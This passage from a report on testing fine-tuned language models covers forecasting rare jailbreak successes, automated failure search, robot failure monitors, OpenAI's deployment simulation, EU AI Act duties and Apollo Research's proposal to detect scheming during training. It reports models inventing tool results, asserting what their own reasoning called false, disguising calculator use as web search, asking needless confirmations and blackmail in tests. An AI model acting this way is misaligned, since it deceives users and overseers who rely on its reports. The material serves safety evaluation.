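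Estimates for language tasks were also accurate when the models came from several bases. With eleven language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families, the estimation errors on question answering and sentence pairs were between 0.4% and 6.6%. The hospital therefore has a practical reason to fine-tune a second or third base, even if it intends to use only one. Mixing bases is riskier for images, because different bases can follow different accuracy lines.

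Those low errors come from datasets where the agreement points fitted a line closely, with an R² above 0.95. Estimates can be far less accurate when the fit is slightly looser, which is why the team set such a strict limit. On one excluded set of blurred images, the R² was 0.93, but the estimate was off by about 65%. A simpler method based on the models' own confidence was off by 25%.

It is unclear how well any of this carries over to the long answers that language models now write. A model that summarises notes usually keeps its base model's output layer, so there is no new layer to initialise randomly. Two good summaries may also agree on every drug without sharing a sentence, so evaluators must first define agreement. Confidence is hard to use instead, since *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) notes that structured outputs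 such as text are harder to calibrate than single labels. Saxena and colleagues found the pattern in generated answers to questions when they combined several base models. But it did not hold for versions of OLMo-7B that had not been fine-tuned, and the team left long-form writing for later work.

There seems to be little such work so far. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested agreement again, but on image models. The rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.926 on artistic pictures of familiar objects and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. Even with a good ranking, a shared base model could make all the estimates too high.

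For a single clinic, labelling some notes is probably better. If the tool is correct on 75% of notes, a random sample of 400 gives its accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, with no assumption about lines. Agreement is more useful when the hospital has fifty clinics and wants to know which to check first.

### Forecasting the rarest failures

A sample of 400 notes will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from a test in which nothing goes wrong. The method works because a model may still give a harmful answer to a request it normally refuses if someone sends the request enough times.

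For each test request x, they estimate p(x), the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They do this by sampling many replies or, more cheaply, by reading the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful reply. They then convert p into a score that spreads out the small values:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. If there are m test requests, S is roughly i/(m + 1) at the i-th highest score. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line for the highest scores, so the team fits

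log S(ψ) = aψ + b

to the ten highest, where a is negative. Among n requests in real use, the worst should be about one in n, so setting S = 1/n gives its expected score as −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 requests designed to make its tool reveal another patient's details. The most effective one succeeds 0.1% of the time, which gives it a score of −1.93. If the top score rises by 0.5 on the fitted line for every tenfold increase in requests, the top score among 100,000 requests should be about −0.93, which corresponds to a success probability of 8%.

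Many small risks can also add up. If each request i gets one reply, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, this is 63%, although no single request is dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

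A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it can still help a developer distinguish a negligible risk from one that needs work. The tests relied on the assumption that requests in use come from the same source as the test requests, but real attackers change their methods when one fails. The ten highest scores also vary a good deal from one test set to the next.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the risk was that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models (Qwen and Gemma models with 270 million to 32 billion weights).

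Their analysis separates the forecast's error into parts. Chance variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high. If the true scores curve away from a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. It will be too low if the test set omits a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of all prompts. If prompts are drawn at random, a test set of 44 has an 87% chance of containing no such attacks, and a set of 891 has a 6% chance. If the test set contains none and the scores on other prompts are unrelated to these attacks, no formula can recover information about them.

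Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for real use. They make a forecast from the small set, measure its error on the larger one, and fine-tune the model to reduce that error. Because a model could also become predictable by becoming more dangerous, their main method blocks the part of each update that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

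In a game where a small Qwen model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less cut the error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely, so the 60-fold improvement in the forecast matters less here than it seems to. On the toxic prompts, the first training runs ruined the models' replies. A gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets.

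The remedy may help a developer who needs many forecasts from small tests, but it first requires a large set of scored prompts. A model can also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a version of the game with a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

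### Finding the kinds of input that fail

Neither method shows what the failures have in common. *PROBELLM* (Yue Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such patterns. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter starts from questions in existing tests and writes new ones with checkable answers. The program then compares the target model's answers with the correct ones and uses the results to choose the next questions.

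The program has two ways of writing a new question. "Macro" search looks for a topic unlike those already covered, while "micro" search changes details of an earlier question to see whether the failure recurs. To choose which question v to build on, it adds the failure rate so far to a bonus for questions it has rarely used:

E(v)/N(v) + β√(log N(u)/N(v))

N(v) is the number of new questions built on v, and E(v) is how many of those the model failed. N(u) is the number of new questions built on u, the question v came from, and β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose N(u) is 12 and β is 0.5. A question with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.85, and one with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 1.06. The program builds on the second question because two attempts are too few to judge it by.

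A language model then describes what went wrong in each failure, and the program represents the question and this description together as a list of numbers. The program groups failures whose lists are similar and leaves out those that fit no group. To label each group, a language model is given some typical failures, along with borderline failures paired with similar questions that the target got right. These pairs help to show where the weakness ends.

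The table compares the groups found this way with groups formed from the same models' failures on existing tests.

| Model | Groups from existing tests | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral-14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

For Llama, multiplying the columns gives about 240 grouped failures in both cases, so the larger number of groups does not come from more failures. Micro search produces close variants of the same question, which form small, tight groups, so some of the extra groups may reflect the search method more than the model. Between 31.7% and 50.5% of the failures fitted no group, depending on the target model. On Llama, the figure was 37.0%, compared with 60.9% and 77.2% for two earlier methods.

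Such a search looks for questions the model gets wrong, so its error rates do not estimate how often users will see failures. Llama, for example, failed 86% of the questions generated from one general-knowledge test. The search also needs answers that a program can check, so it suits drug doses better than the tone of a letter to a patient. And because the same language model writes the questions and judges the answers, it could miss errors that it shares with the model being tested.

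For an adapted model, the most useful extra step would be to give every failed question to the base model too, to separate defects the adapted model inherited from those that adaptation caused. Huang and colleagues did not run this comparison, but they fine-tuned models on the failures they found. This improved the models on similar questions and left their scores on general tests about the same. The gains levelled off after 150 to 200 examples.

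### Warnings from a robot's internal activity

Some failures can be detected from a model's internal activity before they happen. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict failures from the internal activity of models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The network gives a failure score at every step and assigns likely failures to one of ten kinds, such as a missed grasp. The team trained it only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure, so that it would learn warning signs instead of detecting failures that had already happened, such as a dropped object.

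The score is the percentage of failures the monitor caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random would score at most about 20.

| Test | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks | Best earlier learned monitor, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 42.3 |
| Simulation, new combinations of skill and object | 67.0 | 47.0 | 46.2 |
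| Simulation, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Real robot, new tasks | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

The new monitor clearly outperformed the earlier ones on new skills but barely did so elsewhere, and it was only slightly better than chance on a real robot with a new task. It also had difficulty identifying the kind of failure. On unseen tasks in simulation, its top three guesses included the correct kind up to 44% more often than always guessing the most common kinds would have. If all ten kinds occur in the test, that is a top-three accuracy of up to about 43% instead of 30%.

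The team also calibrated the alarm threshold to keep both false alarms and missed failures within chosen limits. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the limits, the procedure found no threshold it could certify, which is useful to know before release. When it did certify one, the limit on false alarms held in every run on familiar tasks but in only 40% to 86% of runs on unseen tasks.

This monitor runs while the robot is working, so developers can't use it to estimate beforehand how often the robot will fail. It also can't identify kinds of failure beyond its ten. It could still help testers before release by showing them which attempts to examine and when each one began to go wrong.

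### Replaying old conversations with the new model

The most direct way to estimate how often a model will misbehave is to try it on the requests it will probably receive. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes conversations that users had with the previous model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts how often each known kind occurs. After release, the team applies the same measurements to users' conversations with the new model and compares the results.

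One advantage of simulated conversations is that the new model is less likely to recognise them as tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For kinds of harmful content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, while results from the difficult prompts did so for 7.

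These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning called false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
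| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for invented tool results was very accurate, and no one could have made it from the previous model's rate. The forecast for calculator use was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error on the team's main measure was slightly larger. It did better when rates changed a lot, coming closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

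Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and actual rates across three releases. Even a crude prediction can achieve a high correlation here, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the prediction.

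The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones about six weeks later, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from the later forecasts. The first forecasts did not significantly beat either the previous rates or the difficult prompts.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects they differed mainly because it generated the simulated replies with a different set-up from the one that serves real users, which it has since corrected. Tools are harder to simulate because their responses can depend on files and services outside the conversation. The team had a language model imitate these responses in about 120,000 coding sessions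 by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, another model could not tell simulated sessions from real ones. It picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these aids.

Even a perfect simulation would miss some failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only because the new model can do more. The team excluded conversations with attached files and those from business customers, so its rates may not apply to those conversations. It also regenerated only one reply per conversation, although regenerating several did not improve the estimates in early experiments.

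Only one example supports the claim that the audit can find new problems. The audit would have found the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, but the team ran this check only after the release.

Outside testers can use public conversations instead. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to decide whether to release a model.

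### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models | Accuracy on new data | Unlabelled new data, labelled old data and several models with different errors | Mistakes that the models share |
| Extrapolation from the highest scores | Risk from the worst request | A probability of failure for each test request | Dangerous kinds of request absent from the test |
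| ProbeLLM | Kinds of failure | Questions with checkable answers | How often failures occur in use, and faults in open-ended writing |
| Robot monitor | Failures about to happen | Internal activity and labelled failed attempts | New kinds of failure, and many failures on unfamiliar tasks |
| Deployment simulation | How often known misbehaviour occurs | Recent conversations, realistic tools and a reliable judge | Very rare failures and new uses |

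The hospital could combine several of these methods without much new technology. It could run its old and new tools on last year's notes, which it already has, and have a pharmacist check a sample of the cases where they differ. Summarising a note takes one reply and usually no outside tools, so the hospital would not have to simulate any. But OpenAI compared successive versions of its own general model, and nobody has shown that the method is equally accurate for a model fine-tuned by a customer.

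Replaying notes would miss a dangerous drug combination that both tools overlook, so the pharmacist should also check some notes on which the tools agree. A search like ProbeLLM's could generate more notes with known drug combinations, and the replay would then show how common such notes are on the wards. Neither step would show how the tool responds to someone trying to extract a patient's details, because last year's notes contain no such attempts. The hospital needs a separate set of attacks to test that, and its extrapolated estimate of the risk will be too low if the set lacks the most effective kind of attack.

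## Who should test adapted models, and what a research programme would measure

These tests take money and expertise, and the company that trained the base model usually has more of both than the hospital. But only the hospital has its own notes and can say which errors would hurt its patients.

### Three research agendas

In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues observed that foundation models are awkward to evaluate because they are one step removed from any specific task. They proposed testing base models directly, and testing adapted models while controlling for the resources available for adapting each one. They also pointed out that standard learning theory does not fully explain models that are trained in one phase and adapted in another.

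*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Usman Anwar and colleagues, 2024) poses more than 200 research questions, including whether fine-tuning removes a harmful ability or only suppresses it, and how far AI agents built on the same model would fail together.

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 agenda from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, makes forecasting a goal in itself. One of its research questions is which signals, such as training records or patterns in test results, best predict later misbehaviour.

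| Agenda | Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Do adapted models inherit the base's defects? | Some do, depending on the defect and the method, but nobody has a general rate |
| 2024 | Does fine-tuning remove harmful abilities? | Often it only suppresses them, since a little harmless training can bring back compliance with harmful requests |
| 2024 | Do systems on one base fail together? | More often than chance, though much of the overlap has other causes |
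| 2026 | What causes emergent misalignment? | The persona account has the best support but does not explain every result |
| 2026 | Which signals predict failures in advance? | Past failures and the training data help, but not enough to replace testing |
| 2026 | Which forms of oversight withstand errors that evaluators share? | Choosing varied models helps slightly |

Researchers understand the mechanisms by which adapted models fail better than they understand how often those models fail. A laboratory can study a mechanism by fine-tuning a few models, but measuring how often adapted models keep a fault requires many models with recorded histories and results on the same tests.

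### Testing the base or every adaptation

The case for testing the base model is partly economic. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, appeal to the principle that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For general-purpose models, that is generally the original developer, because one company can act at the source instead of a thousand acting separately. Everyone who built on the IBM model with 146 descendants, for example, could learn of a problem from one good test of that model.

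But that test would not detect the effects of each adapter's own data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts, concludes that test results do not predict how a model will behave after someone modifies it. It warns that even a small change, including fine-tuning by a customer, can override safety features. Later experiments have confirmed this.

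Testing every adapted model would catch more failures, but the Institute also found that evaluation takes a lot of time, money and labour. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reported that few organisations could rigorously assess the most capable models, and that a lack of technical standards led to inconsistent methods.

Much of the work of testing is preparing the test, and adapters could share that part. Suppose a pharmacist needs 40 hours to label 400 notes. If 146 adapters each prepared their own set, the labelling would take 5,840 hours. With a shared set it would take 40, and each adapter would only have to run its model and check the answers. The shared notes wouldn't contain abbreviations specific to one hospital, so each adapter would still need a small local sample.

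Hacker and Holweg propose that the base model's developer test it under general conditions, and that the adapter repeat those tests on the modified model and add others for the intended use. Comparing the results also helps settle who is responsible. If a car insurance chatbot discriminates against some customers, they would hold the original developer ultimately responsible if the base model does the same, and the adapter responsible if only the modified model does.

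This comparison resembles the rough sorting of defects into inherited and induced, and it has the same weakness. If fine-tuning brings out a tendency that the base model already had but never showed in ordinary tests, the comparison would make the adapter wholly responsible for it.

Hacker and Holweg suggest a lighter routine for small firms, which would think through the consequences, follow codes of conduct and fill in standard documents, but would still be liable for harm. Less paperwork seems reasonable, but a small firm's fine-tuning can change a model as much as a large firm's, so the before-and-after comparison is most worth keeping.

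### Compute, data or use as the trigger

A regulator could treat every fine-tuned model as substantially changed until tests showed otherwise. Hacker and Holweg think this would reflect the risks accurately but be too burdensome for many of those who adapt models. The alternative is to make the duty depend on something easier to establish.

Computing power is the simplest trigger for testing, because whoever adapts the model can calculate it in advance and an authority can check it. But it is a poor measure of how far behaviour will change. Training on as few as 100 harmless examples has undone most of a model's refusals. Adding standing instructions or documents for the model to consult can also change its answers without any training.

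A data-based trigger would depend on what the training examples contain. Hacker and Holweg would combine it with the compute threshold, so either could make the adapter responsible. They call the check consequence scanning, a structured review of how a change could affect everyone concerned. Training on hate speech would count as a substantial change whatever its size, while training on well-curated industrial data generally would not. The check would catch a dataset of harmful medical advice but would probably miss the 100 everyday instructions, because nothing in them looks dangerous.

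The argument for basing testing requirements on how a model is used is that the same fault does more harm in some settings than in others. For example, an invented fact matters more in medical advice than in a birthday poem. Applying such a rule requires no knowledge of how the model was trained, but the rule covers only the uses on its list. In an example from Hacker and Holweg, someone fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech and offers it as a chatbot, which is not a high-risk use under EU law.

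Another possible trigger, inferred from the experiments and not part of these proposals, is a measured difference between the base and adapted models on a short common test. With 400 harmful prompts, a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10% is about 2.7 times its standard error, so the test would usually detect it. It would usually miss a rise from 5% to 6%, so dangerous uses would need fuller tests whatever the short one showed.

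### How EU law treats a modified model

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. The hospital's base is a model, and the tool doctors use, with its screens and instructions, is a system. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is its provider, and must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk under the Act, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

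The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines that it published that July. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is

C_mod > C_base / 3

where C_mod is the computing power used for the modification and C_base is the amount used to train the original. A modifier who does not know C_base and cannot estimate it uses a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

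Suppose the hospital's base model has 8 billion weights, was trained on 15 trillion tokens and is not classed as a systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so C_base is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³, and the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. The hospital fine-tunes all the weights on three passes through 10,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each. That is 30 million tokens, so C_mod is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. The threshold is about 170,000 times higher, and the hospital would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. If the hospital had to use the fallback figure, the threshold would still be about 23,000 times C_mod.

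Even much larger projects might stay below the one-third threshold. Post-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about a fifth as long as pretraining it, so if another company had done that work with similar hardware, it would probably have used less than a third of the original compute. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

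The Commission's reasoning is harder to defend for small changes. The Commission holds that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will alter systemic risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller modifications. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest otherwise, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a model broadly, and the provider may never see those examples.

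The duty to test can also depend on who does the training. When a provider trains its own model further, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, and if that model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing the risks. A customer who makes a small change to the model does not become a provider under the compute criterion. When a customer fine-tunes through a provider's online service, who counts as the modifier depends on the case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

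Modifiers who cross the threshold have to document only their own changes and data. If they started from a model with systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Hacker and Holweg argue that the Act could make some smaller modifiers responsible too, but no court has settled the point.

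Separate rules apply to high-risk uses, however little computing power the adaptation used. Hacker and Holweg read them to mean that a personnel department becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few job applicants. But the EU has postponed these rules. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that they will apply to listed uses such as employment from 2 December 2027, and to safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The later date would matter to the hospital if its drug warnings were part of a medical device. Systems already in use when the rules take effect will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly.

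The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's summary of that summer's changes does not mention any change to the one-third criterion. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify.

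These rules do little to give the hospital a baseline for its own tests. Providers must tell companies that build on their models about intended tasks, technical requirements and training data, but the European Commission's list of what they must share does not mention test results. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt from sharing any of this information.

### Third-party assessment of training runs

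Most outside testers see a model only when training is nearly over. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that outsiders also examine how the most capable models changed during post-training. The main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A finished model could escape detection if it misbehaved only when nobody could catch it and its reasoning was too obscure to interpret. Versions saved earlier in training might still show the problem openly.

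The proposal has three parts, each of which needs different access:

- **Checkpoint evaluations.** Assessors test versions of the model saved during training and read its unedited reasoning. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for them, or give them direct access so that they can follow up on what they find.
- **Data inspections.** Assessors examine the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement learning tasks and rewards, and the answers the model gave during training. To interpret these, they also need details of the training method.
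- **Process reviews.** The developer records what it noticed during training and how it responded, for example by adding data or restarting from an earlier version.

Data inspections are the hardest to arrange because the material is commercially valuable. Apollo Research suggests keeping large datasets on the developer's computers and limiting how much data can leave. That limit would not protect a training method short enough to describe in a few sentences, so assessors would also sign confidentiality agreements. Trials could begin with an old training run, or with only the data used in training between two versions that behave very differently.

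Process reviews need less sensitive access and have good evidence behind them. For example, Anthropic's training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the blackmail score but not the results of the wider audits. An assessor who saw only the final score could easily have thought the problem was solved, but a review of the added training data would have given them reason to doubt it.

The case for checkpoint evaluations is more speculative. Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but it is very uncertain about this. It notes that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments. It also plans to run such assessments, so it has an interest in making them standard. One practical advantage is that assessors can work while training continues, without delaying a release.

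The proposal concerns frontier developers, and assessing their training runs would not reveal how later training on a hospital's notes changed a model. A hospital that trains its own copy could save a few versions during training and log every change to its data. This would take little effort and would show whether harmful answers had peaked partway through training, as they did in several models.

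### Measurements for a research programme

A research programme would first need records of which base model each adapted model came from. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary register of modified models and a repository of the original bases, so that investigators could test a base later. Storage is feasible because model files range from gigabytes to terabytes. If a developer had not deposited a copy of its original model, they would also have courts presume that this model was at fault unless the developer showed otherwise. This presumption would require new legislation. For research, the register should also list the exact version of the base, the fine-tuning method and the learning rate. This recommendation is inferred from how much those choices changed the results of earlier experiments.

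Shared test cases would turn the records into rates. Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on a base and its modified version, and the rest of this design extends that idea. Let b be the number of cases the base fails, j the number that both models fail, a the number that only the adapted model fails, and n the total. Then

inheritance rate = j / b

induced failure rate = a / (n − b)

Suppose the base fails 100 of 1,000 cases, and the hospital's model fails 70 of the same cases and 20 others. The inheritance rate is 70%, and the induced failure rate is 20 of the 900 cases the base got right, or 2.2%. But some of those 70 cases may be hard for any model. If the hospital fine-tunes an unrelated base on the same notes and that model fails 40 of the same 100 cases, only the 30-point difference is evidence of inheritance. Repeated runs would show how much of that difference is noise.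 Across many families of models, these figures would give the rate that was missing from the 2021 claim about inherited defects.

Publishing failed adaptations would make such rates more reliable. This is also an inference from the evidence; the agendas don't propose it. Suppose 50 of 200 fine-tuned models fail, but their developers publish all 150 successes and only ten of the failures. The published failure rate would be about 6%, when the true rate is 25%. Any forecaster fitted to the published cases would predict too few failures.

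Forecasts registered before training would show whether predictions work on new cases. Schmidt Sciences asks for signals that predict failures, and we infer that registering forecasts is one way to test them. OpenAI's experience supports registration. If the team had published only its improved forecasts for GPT-5.4, readers would not have known that its first ones did not significantly beat the old rates. The number of cases also matters. If a forecaster gives each of 100 separate fine-tuning runs a 20% chance of failure, about 20 should fail, with a standard deviation of four. Forty failures would show that the forecasts were badly wrong, but 25 would be only weak evidence of that.

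### Several bases or one that is easy to repair

Bommasani and colleagues described a foundation model as a single point of failure and a prime target for attack, but they also saw that improving one shared model could improve many products at once. The evidence suggests that the better choice between one shared model and several depends on whether anyone can turn to a second system.

When firms build their hiring tools on different base models, an applicant rejected by one firm can have a second chance at another. A patient usually has only one hospital's tool, so patients benefit more if a single hospital uses two tools built on different base models and has a pharmacist review the cases where they disagree. Even then the gain is limited, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

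Sharing a base model can limit the harm from faults because the provider can repair it for everyone at once. Suppose three hospitals use the same base, which has one serious fault, and staff notice the first error it causes. If the provider then repairs the model for all three, one patient is affected. If the hospitals use three bases with a different fault in each, three patients are affected before staff find all the faults. This comparison assumes that the repair works and reaches every hospital. A corrected model can make new mistakes, and hospitals that fine-tuned a downloaded copy would have to repeat their training and tests.

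Most organisations that adapt models are probably better off using one well-maintained base model and keeping a second to check the decisions that could do the most harm. If a rule made each hospital in a region choose a different base model, there would be many more models to test, but each patient would still be assessed by only one.
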